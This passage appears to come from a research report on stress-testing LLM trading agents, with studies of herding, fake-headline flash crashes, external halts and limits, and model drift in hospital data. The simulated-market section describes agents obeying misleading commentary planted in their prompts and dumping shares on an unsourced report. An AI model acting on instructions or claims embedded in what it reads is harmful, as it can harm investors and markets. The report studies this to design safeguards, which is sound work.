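Small changes in wording can affect these results. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors and left only the payoffs, fewer DeepSeek agents chose the action equivalent to redeeming. They suggest that financial language may trigger caution the model learned in training. Replacing the equations with a story about a fund made no significant difference. Evaluators should therefore write each pair in several ways and check that the difference between calm and stress remains.

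Telling a model to act frightened does not reliably create stress. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, gave 32 simulated traders different personalities and had them trade five US stocks at 2024 prices. Instructions to dislike losses had a significant effect in all four models tested, but instructions to follow the majority had a significant effect in only one. Hansen and Lee told their agents to act like people driven partly by greed and fear, but the agents did not herd.

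Raising the hypothetical stakes had little effect. In Hansen and Lee's second version, agents followed their signals 97.3% of the time when the lira was worthless and 95.2% when each lira was worth £1 million. The models may have been steady under pressure, or the sum may have meant nothing to them, whereas the London professionals were playing for real money.

Newer models have replaced all the LLMs in these experiments, and the contrast between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 shows how much can change from one version to the next. Hansen and Lee suggest that better models may be less prone to the color mistake. A firm should repeat paired tests whenever it changes models, since an old result could make the new model look worse or better than it is. The hot stove effect is less likely to become outdated, because it follows from the Q-learning rule and would affect any agent that learns from its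 own payoffs and explores too little.

Written scenarios also leave out much of what makes a real crisis difficult. The DeepSeek agents were given the exact payoffs, the number of investors and, in most versions, the strength of the fund. Investors in a real run have to guess all three while prices move and some of their information is late or wrong. Payne's models had probably been trained on a great deal of writing about Cold War strategy, and they were told plainly that a crisis was under way. A model might also recognize such a scenario as a test.

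An evaluator can make the stressed version of a test more realistic by changing the data instead of the description. A trading agent normally receives prices, orders and account balances, not a message that a panic has begun. The stressed version could keep the same instructions and data format but include falling prices, missing quotes and delayed confirmations.

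## Simulated markets filled with AI agents

In a simulated market, many AI agents trade together and their orders set the price. One agent's sale lowers the price the next agent sees, so researchers can watch whether the group steadies the market or pushes it into a crash. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of LLM trader kept prices close to an asset's true value under ordinary market commentary, but drove them away from it when all the agents read the same misleading commentary.

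### Why adding models stops helping

Ross and colleagues split each agent's trade into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the asset's true value and its price. For example, an agent might buy when an asset worth $120 trades at $100. The remainder is everything else, including responses to recent trends, market stories and the agent's shortage of cash. Different agents' remainders mostly cancel out if they are unrelated, but push the price in the same direction if they are related.

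For a group of N models, the variance of the average remainder is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single model and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of models. The first term shrinks as the group grows. The second does not contain N, so it stays the same however many models join, and it forms what the paper calls a risk floor. The measured variance was 0.021 for a single model and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

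| Number of models | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

Even an unlimited number of these models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones. The models came from four companies, so this limit already includes any benefit from mixing suppliers.

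To measure the correlation, the researchers gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, subtracted the part of each model's trades that a linear fit to the gap could explain, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general ability tests behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, so a bank that adds a second strong model from another company may gain less diversity than it expects.

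The link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Most of the models were also small, and GPT-5.4 nano ranks third of the eight models listed on one of the two ability tests but seventh on the other.

The floor also measures shared behavior, which isn't always shared error. If every strong model sensibly gives weight to the same analyst's view, their remainders will be correlated. Whether this correlation hurts the market depends on whether the analyst is right.

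### Accurate signals and misleading commentary

The next experiment put the agents in a market for one asset. Its true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were LLM agents, all running the same model. Each agent received recent prices, its own holdings and a slightly inaccurate signal of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the traders' net orders.

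As LLM agents replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely with all three models tested. When only LLM agents remained, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most capable model had the largest error because it traded most cautiously on differences between the price and the true value. The comparison with random traders favors the LLMs, since only the LLMs had any information about the asset's value.

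The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in every round. The neutral comments were generic and pointed in different directions. The misleading comments all said that the value signal was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. Suppose the true value has just jumped to 120 while the price is still near 100. An agent that lowers the signal by 25% will value the asset at 90, so it will sell when it should buy.

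| Orders that pushed the price toward the true value | Neutral commentary | Misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

With misleading commentary, each increase in the share of LLM agents made prices less accurate. In a market of only LLM agents, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. All three models scored perfectly with neutral commentary, so testing only that condition would have missed the problem.

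Volatility would have been a poor warning sign, as it was in Aldridge's two markets. It rose with the share of LLM agents under both kinds of commentary. Misleading commentary raised it only slightly further for Sonnet, the model whose orders were wrong most often.

The commentary told the agents which estimate to use, so the experiment may have measured how readily they follow instructions more than their financial judgment. It also had no human traders for comparison, and people might defer to eight unanimous analysts too. Still, agents that read news will come across text that tells them what to do, and the harm to the market is the same whether they act on it because it persuaded them or because they were following instructions.

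Mixing models from different families would probably not have helped. Ross and colleagues divide the remainder into a part shared by models of the same family, a part shared by all agents because of their common circumstances, and a part unique to each agent. Mixing families reduces only the first part, whereas the commentary reached every agent and so contributed to the second.

The results come from five runs per setting with accurate information and three with commentary. Those are enough runs to see a fivefold increase in error, but too few to estimate how often a rare collapse would happen.

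### How one headline causes a crash

A false story can do similar damage without any instruction to trade on it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three LLMs trade, then simulated markets containing hundreds of agents that traded the same way. They showed each model 108 snapshots of a stock three times. The model had 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. Half the snapshots included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

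| Model | Sold after the fake report | Sold after a price fall alone, with the position already losing money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 89% after a 6% fall |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | up to 33% |

When the models sold in response to the report, they sold all or nearly all of their shares in one order. That may be reasonable for one small investor, whose 300 shares barely move the price.

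The simulated market ran for an hour, and the true value of a share was $100 throughout. Value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Each AI agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. The researchers had measured this four-minute delay in a popular open-source trading agent.

Steady selling in this market lowers the price until the value traders buy as fast as the others sell. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by about 200/80, or $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%.

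A group of 400 agents also owns 120,000 shares, but nearly all of them reach the market within four minutes of the headline. At about 470 shares a second, the same calculation gives a fall of $5.80. The simulated fall was larger, at 9.6%, probably because the shares arrived in irregular blocks of 300 and each block moved the price further as the market became more volatile. When each sale was split into four smaller orders, groups of 200 agents stopped causing crashes, which supports this explanation.

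The researchers counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. A trial with only 100 of these agents would therefore have looked almost harmless. With 300 or more agents of any of the three models, every run crashed. With 400 agents, the agents' own investors lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with investors who did nothing.

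The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026. But all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and follow the same model's decisions, so the comparison shows only that the number is plausible.

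### Selling into a fall that has already begun

The agents could also deepen a crash they did not start. A large sale modeled on the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2% without agents, by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and by 23.7% with 800. The agents did not sell at first, but they began selling during the fall once it had left them with a loss.

Luna agents had no effect on this crash because they did not trade on price changes alone. But 400 of them crashed the market after the fake headline as reliably as DeepSeek agents did. Evaluators therefore need to test separately whether a model will start a fall and whether it will worsen one.

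When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four, the fall grew from 9.2% to 35.9%, because they sold again before the value traders had absorbed their earlier sales.

In most of these runs, the agents followed a table of the measured probabilities instead of calling an LLM for each decision. In a check with live calls to Luna after the headline, 200 agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs, the same number as with the table. The results for falling prices are less precise because each entry in the table comes from only nine answers. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the smaller sell program into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%.

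Replaying real hoaxes can be a poor test of AI agents because the model may remember them. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. When Gemini read the original message, it sold in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies named the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96% of decisions. Gemini had apparently remembered the event, so its response to the original message is weak evidence of how it would treat a new hoax.

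### Why the exchange's pause did not start

US exchanges have a safeguard called Limit Up-Limit Down for sudden falls in individual stocks. In Wang and Saxena's version, which follows the rule for large stocks, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The fake headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

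The moving average explains this. Suppose the price is $100 for a minute and then falls steadily to $92 over the next four. The five-minute average is $96.80, so the limit, 5% lower, is $91.96. The price has dropped by 8% without reaching the limit because the average fell too. The same drop within one minute would have reached the limit well before $92. The agents staggered their sales over four minutes and so avoided the pause without trying to.

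The pause did help in the larger crash, where the initial sale was faster. It started about twice per run and reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%, which was still deeper than the 9.2% fall without the agents. The 2010 pause in E-mini trading did not depend on a recent average price.

### Halts and limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena then tested three controls that do not rely on the LLM's judgment. An automatic halt freezes the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits cap each agent's position and stop the agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A source check prevents an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it.

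| Average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents | Fake headline | Small sell program | Large sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source check only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With all three models, the halt and the limits together stopped the agents from causing or deepening a crash. The source check worked against the fake headline, but it could not help when the agents were reacting to prices. It could also fail against a more convincing hoax. In 2000, a news wire that many traders trusted carried a false press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

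The effect of a limit depends heavily on what it makes an agent do. The hard limits made the agent stop trading and keep its shares. When the researchers instead used a stop-loss, which sells the shares once the loss reaches 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits, as happened with portfolio insurance in 1987.

The researchers tested whether a halt traps investors in a falling stock by lowering the stock's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, so many investors sold too cheaply. With the halt and the limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

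The halt can also trigger on calm days, because the agents' ordinary trades can set it off. It stopped 400 DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times per calm hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. In the simulation, a fall of roughly 16 cents triggers the halt, and a single order for 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents, so two such sales close together are enough. Real prices are less orderly than simulated ones, so a firm would have to choose between more false alarms and a higher threshold. Raising the simulation's threshold by two-thirds cut the DeepSeek halts to 0.2 per calm hour, and the halt still contained the crashes.

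The larger problem is that a halt also stops the AI agents from buying. The halt works in this simulation because the value traders always stay and always know the true value, so the market loses nothing essential when the agents stop. If the agents had been supplying most of the liquidity, halting them would have removed the buyers. The halt also blocked the purchases that Gemini agents sometimes made after a fall.

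Few designers seem to have faced this choice yet. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for LLM trading agents and found none that described a halt that works without waiting for the LLM. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model.

### Bubbles without bad news

AI agents can also misprice an asset when nobody misleads them. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) repeated a classic laboratory experiment on bubbles with 14 different LLMs. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded a share for 20 rounds. Each round, the share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. The average dividend was 0.7, so the share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, throughout.

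On average, prices rose above 14 in the early rounds and then fell back, as they often do with human subjects. But results differed widely between models. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost perfectly, while prices in markets of GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 70B were typically off by about 10, or more than 70% of the share's value. With Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of Llama 3.1 70B, they were off by about 0.2.

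The agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. During bubbles, their written plans more often described buying overpriced shares to resell at a higher price. This resembles the behavior of the riders in Aldridge's model. Another LLM scored the plans, so they are weaker evidence than the price data.

Mixing two models in one market sometimes reduced mispricing. A market split between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini had a much smaller bubble than one with GPT-4o Mini alone. With some other pairs, mispricing was about as bad as in a market with only the worse model, so a few well-behaved agents do not guarantee a stable market.

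Prompts also affected bubbles, which shrank when every agent's prompt warned against chasing trends and told it to focus on the share's value, and grew when prompts encouraged trend-following. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilizing instructions in commercial trading agents. But such a rule would give all the agents another shared input. The stabilizing instructions worked in this experiment because the agents could calculate the share's correct value exactly. In a crisis, a shared instruction to trust one's own valuation could keep all the agents buying an asset that had really lost its value.

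### Agents that act alike and agents that disagree

These results seem to conflict with those of the fund-redemption game, in which copies of one DeepSeek model split between staying and leaving. The difference arises partly because Anand and colleagues compared single answers from the copies, while Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model before comparing models. Averaging removed much of the kind of random variation that had divided the copies.

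Random disagreement also matters less in a large group than it seems to. If 400 agents each have an independent 50% chance of selling, about 200 will sell, and the number will be between 180 and 220 in roughly 95% of cases, so the total is easy to predict. In the variance formula, this disagreement is in the first term, which shrinks as the group grows. The floor on the variance comes from whatever makes all the agents more likely to sell at once.

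The situations also differed. In the middle range of the redemption game, the payoffs did not determine the best choice, whereas a report of an accounting investigation is a clear reason to sell.

Traders who disagree at first about whether to sell can come to agree, because the first sales lower the price for everyone. The investors in the redemption game never saw anyone else leave, but in Wang and Saxena's market, agents that held at first could sell at their next turn, after the price had fallen and their position had lost money.

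Differences between agents still helped by raising the number needed for a crash.

| How the agents differed | Crashes after the headline, 200 agents | Crashes after the headline, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All followed the DeepSeek policy on the same four-minute cycle | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed equally | 92% | 100% |
| Only half received the headline | 0% | 100% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
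| Decision cycles from one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing models barely changed the result because all three usually sold in response to the headline. Varying the timing helped most because it spread the sales out, but with 600 agents the market still crashed in 97% of runs. An evaluator who finds that agents disagree should therefore test more of them, and let them see one another's effect on the price, before concluding that the disagreement protects the market.

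No study here tested the same models in both the redemption game and a market with changing prices. Such a test would show how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the models.

### Market makers that cannot leave

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is building a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) will compare LLM-based portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. It aims, among other things, to find what makes the agents' decisions correlated and whether they amplify stress. The project was still under way in June 2026, and its page gives no results.

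Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the bank's tests will focus on herding that could amplify selloffs. *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, adds that officials are considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches. The headline runs suggest that such a breaker would need a trigger that gradual selling would also set off.

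*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could also threaten the supply of liquidity. None of the simulations above tests this. In Ross and colleagues' market, a market maker always quotes buy and sell prices 0.5% apart, regardless of what has happened or how much it has already bought. Wang and Saxena make the price up to five times as sensitive to orders when volatility rises. This imitates the effect of market makers pulling back, but a formula controls it and no agent decides to leave. Their value traders also never run out of money, so the price is bound to recover.

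Both simulations also used scripted news. The agents could not check a story, wait for a denial or watch other investors grow doubtful, any of which might have ended the selling sooner. On the other hand, the traders who steadied the market never heard the rumor.

Testing whether market makers withdraw under stress would require a simulated market in which agents supply the standing orders. Lopez-Lira (2025) built one with LLM traders in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, where unfilled orders stay on a list until someone trades with them. Researchers could make some agents market makers, with limited capital and permission to stop quoting, and run the same agents in calm and falling markets. Recording the quantity on offer each second would show whether the market makers stayed. Repeating the falling market with the automatic halt switched on would show whether a control that prevents amplification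 also removes the last buyers.

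## Tests of performance when conditions change

A simulated market produces its own prices, so its results depend on how realistic it is. Evaluators can also test a model on real data recorded under different conditions from its training data, and measure how much worse it performs. Many of the best examples come from hospitals, where the Covid pandemic abruptly changed which patients arrived and how staff treated them.

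### Changed inputs and changed relationships

A distribution shift can change a model's inputs, the relationship between inputs and outcomes, or both. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) define a change in inputs as a change in P(x), where x is the information the model receives about a case. A change in the relationship is a change in P(y|x), the probability of outcome y given x.

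Their data came from the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England. The inputs changed in spring 2020, when fewer people came in with wounds and similar injuries, so the average patient was older and sicker. The relationship between symptoms and admission would have changed if the hospital had also started admitting patients it would have sent home with the same symptoms a year earlier. In a market, the inputs change when daily price moves get bigger, and the relationship changes when falls that used to reverse begin to continue, as when β changes sign in Aldridge's model.

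An evaluator can detect a change in inputs as soon as they arrive, but detecting a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes requires outcome data, which may come too late to help in a crisis. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a monitor that needs no outcomes and tested it on records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor detected no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single period, because averaging over the longer period hid the worst weeks. With a moving 14-day window, it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

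### Splitting data by time and by regime

The usual way to test a model is to set aside some of the data at random. If the data include a crisis, some of its days go into training and others into the test, so the model has already been trained on the conditions the test is supposed to introduce. Training on earlier data and testing on later data avoids this.

Duckworth and colleagues trained a model on 40,309 emergency visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the pandemic and 4,726 from during it. The model ranked a randomly chosen admitted patient as higher risk than a randomly chosen discharged one 85.6% of the time before the pandemic and 82.6% of the time during it.

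Another common score, average precision, rose during the pandemic, although the model had not improved. It rewards correct predictions of admission, and these became easier to make because a larger share of patients needed a bed. A trading program that always predicts falling prices would look better in a crash for the same reason. Evaluators should therefore check whether a score depends on how common the outcome is.

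Models also become less accurate as they age, even without a crisis. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives the example of a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. The paper estimates that among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model would miss one more of the 11 sepsis cases and give seven more false alarms than it would have among the earlier patients. An evaluator can separate the effects of aging from those of stress by testing on a later calm period as well as a crisis, as the Southampton study did.

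Another method is to leave an entire regime, such as a crisis, out of training and test the model on it. With records of three crises, an evaluator could train the model three times, leaving out a different crisis each time. The result also depends on which setting is used for training and which for testing. Subasri and colleagues found that models trained at academic hospitals also worked at community hospitals, but not the reverse.

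A model may be less accurate in new conditions because the task is harder there for any model, rather than because the conditions are unfamiliar. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, give the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs, which might do worse in a new region because the wheat there grows more densely. They recommend testing a model trained only on the old conditions and one that has also seen the new ones on the same data. Panics may likewise be hard to predict even for a model trained on panics, but few evaluators have enough crisis data to make this comparison.

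### Reporting the worst group

In an invented example, two models each handle 900 calm cases and 100 stressed ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in calm cases | 810 of 900 (90%) | 860 of 900 (96%) |
| Correct in stressed cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Correct overall | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Expected accuracy if half of all cases become stressed | 90% | 68% |

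An evaluator who reported only the overall score would rate the models as equal, and one who tested only calm cases would choose Model B. Reporting accuracy for the worst group avoids both mistakes if that group is large enough. If Model B got four of only ten stressed cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from 12% to 74%.

Real models have gaps of this size. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets whose test conditions differ from the training conditions in realistic ways. The table gives results for models trained by the standard method.

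| Task | What the harder test changed | Accuracy in the ordinary test | Accuracy in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumors in tissue images | A hospital absent from training | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Detecting toxic online comments | The worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Predicting ratings from product reviews | Reviewers near the bottom of the range instead of the average | 71.9% | 53.8% |
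| Identifying land use from satellite images | Later years, in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing computer code | Software projects absent from training | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Koh and colleagues chose these datasets because accuracy fell sharply, and they left out several real shifts that caused little or no drop. The results therefore show how large the losses can be, but not how often they occur.

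Shifts can also combine. In the satellite task, the gap between regions appeared only in images from later years, so comparing regions using only older images would have missed it. A financial crisis changes volatility, trading volume and other traders' behavior at the same time, so testing each change separately could miss a similar interaction.

Training methods designed for distribution shift mostly did no better than standard training. The main exception was the toxic-comment task, where a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised accuracy on that group from 56% to 70%. The method could give the group extra weight because the training data contained it, but developers cannot do this for a type of crisis that is missing from their data.

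### Whether confidence stays calibrated

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen, so that about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out as predicted. A model can be poorly calibrated and still rank cases correctly. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023.

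The model's ranking score rose slightly in the later years, from 0.860 to 0.875. But the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual admission rates rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. Its forecast of the number of beds the hospital would need, which had been almost exact, was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The hospital saw about 208 emergency patients a day, so adding 3.6 percentage points to every patient's predicted risk would cause an error of that size without changing the ranking.

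The model's predictions were least accurate in the first quarter of 2022, during Western Australia's first major Covid wave. Retraining the model every six months reduced the average error to 4.0 beds a day, but the error still grew over the six years. Williams and colleagues note that each retraining used all the earlier data, so a large recent change could have little influence on the model.

Accurate confidence estimates matter for any system that acts on them. A trading agent that takes larger positions when its confidence is higher needs accurate probabilities, even if it ranks opportunities correctly. An AI service that requests human help only when its confidence is low may do so too rarely if its confidence stays high while it makes more mistakes.

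### When ordinary tests predict performance after a shift

An ordinary test may still show which model will be best after a shift in conditions, even when models lose accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy before and after a range of shifts. In many cases the results, once rescaled, fell close to a straight line. For satellite images, ordinary accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. A developer could therefore choose the model with the best ordinary score and expect it to remain among the best.

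The tumor images were an exception. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than chance) to 95% accurate at a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that with noisy data and irrelevant features, models that do better on the ordinary test can even do worse after a shift, as Model B does in the invented example.

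An evaluator cannot know in advance which pattern a crisis will follow. The straight lines came from shifts such as new photographs, new locations and later years, none of which involved people or programs reacting to one another, as they do in a panic.

### Models that differ only by chance

Models can also perform differently under a shift when only the random numbers used in their training differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers this way. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict how well it would handle the pixelated ones.

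D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the ordinary test do not contain enough information to choose among models that would behave differently elsewhere. They illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of

transmission rate − 1/D

where D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose early records show growth of 0.2 a day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with D = 10 fits them exactly, but so does a rate of 0.7 with D = 2. In the first case, 30% of the population is infected at the peak; in the second, less than 5%. More data from the early days would not help, because both versions fit those days equally well. A forecaster needs information from elsewhere, such as how long patients remain infectious.

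The same study also tested ten models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, which again differed only in random numbers. The models performed similarly on images from camera types used in training, but their performance varied more on a new type. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated on each familiar type, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one.

Another, more familiar cause of failure is training data in which a misleading clue predicts the right answer. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Any accurate model trained on those images would tend to learn the same clue, so models from different developers could fail together, a form of herding. Training several copies of a model with different random numbers helps distinguish the two problems. If all the copies fail in the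 same way, the cause is probably the data, and if the results vary widely, the behavior depends on chance in training.

The results of a shift test, which measures performance when conditions change, apply only to the model tested. Developers should repeat the test after retraining, even if the code and data are the same, because chance can give the new model different weaknesses under stress. Customers of a single AI vendor usually use the same trained model, so they all share any such weakness.

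### Sepsis alerts during Covid

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
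|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had canceled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. That would raise the share of patients with an alert but not the total number of alerts, which rose by 43%. The additional alerts could have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data cannot be used to tell which.

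Even correct alerts can cause harm when staff have no time to respond. Many hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis for bacterial infections, so it may not have suited patients with Covid. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient. Staff lost the alerts during the emergency, as riders lost Waymo's taxis when the company suspended them.

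The case is weaker evidence that the system helped on ordinary days because, according to Wong and colleagues, research had not shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes. It does show that evaluators should measure the number of alerts as well as their accuracy, because a test that scored each patient separately would have missed the burden on nurses.

### Shifts in language models and agents

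In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested whether LLMs, which learn from very varied text, can cope with new users. They used prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They gave small LLMs further training on prompts from one period, group of users or place, then tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those from a version of the same model trained on prompts from the test conditions.

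The models trained on the old conditions lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the prompts came from a different group of users. Evenly matched models would lose no more than half. Both versions answered the same prompts, so harder questions cannot explain the gap. The figures measure how often the answers were worse, but not how much worse they were. Larger models might adapt better.

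Agents are harder to test because one mistake can change everything they see afterward. An agent that misunderstands a request may choose the wrong tool, receive irrelevant information and act on it. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) calls these "cascading" shifts. A test that changes one input and scores one answer at a time cannot measure them.

Few evaluations test systems under realistic changes in conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures robustness by rewording prompts, but acknowledges that real shifts also involve changes in tools, environments and user behavior. A trading agent that handles reworded instructions may still fail when an exchange starts sending prices late. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a test supports claims of robustness only to the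 kind of change it included.

The timing of the change also matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test for models that control robots, distinguishes changes made before a task begins from changes made while the robot is working. A crisis usually begins while a system is in use and already has commitments, such as a market maker's unsold shares. Evaluators should therefore introduce stress partway through a run and record how far performance drops and how long it takes to recover.

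*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tests agents by having them manage a simulated company for 132 months. Most failures occurred around months 40 to 60, when business conditions turned from favorable to adverse. The human comparison player had built up more than $150 million in cash, starting in the first 20 months. Among the agents, only Qwen3.5-9B saved a comparable amount, about $100 million, and it survived the downturn. Most of the others still had close to their initial $15 million.

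A test that ended in month 39 would have recorded few failures, but the danger would already have been visible in the agents' cash balances. Before the Flash Crash, it was similarly visible in the small positions that intermediaries held in E-mini futures.

### Testing models on crises they remember

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past data as if the events were happening now. With an older trading program, an evaluator can keep the test fair by withholding later data. But even when the test data stop the day before an event, an LLM may have memorized what happened next from its training text, as Gemini apparently had with the 2013 Twitter hoax.

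Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, compared the returns of five LLM trading agents in two periods when the market rose by similar amounts (13.8% and 13.4%), one in 2021 and one in late 2024. All the agents used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023 and so could have included information about the first period but not the second. Their returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period. The periods may have differed in other ways, so memorized training data may not explain the whole drop.

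A second experiment supports the explanation. When Li and colleagues altered the news, prices and other information given to the agents, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Some would have stayed the same by chance or because the changes did not matter, but an agent that analyzed its data should have changed its predictions more often. In a separate quiz on past markets, LLMs scored highest, at 93%, on questions about how prices reacted to particular events, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and that kind of knowledge would make a backtest on a crisis unreliable.

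Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested how well models remembered 2,226 dated facts about US share prices, economic data and interest-rate decisions by asking the models to choose the right value from a short list. To avoid rewarding simple guesses, they scored mainly the cases where repeating the previous month's value would be wrong. Random guessing would get about 27% right.

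They then told each model to assume an earlier date and predict the value, as many backtests do. They compared facts from the period that model knew about with later facts.

| Model | Answers it labeled as predictions, known period | Accuracy, known period | Accuracy, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 83% | 39% |
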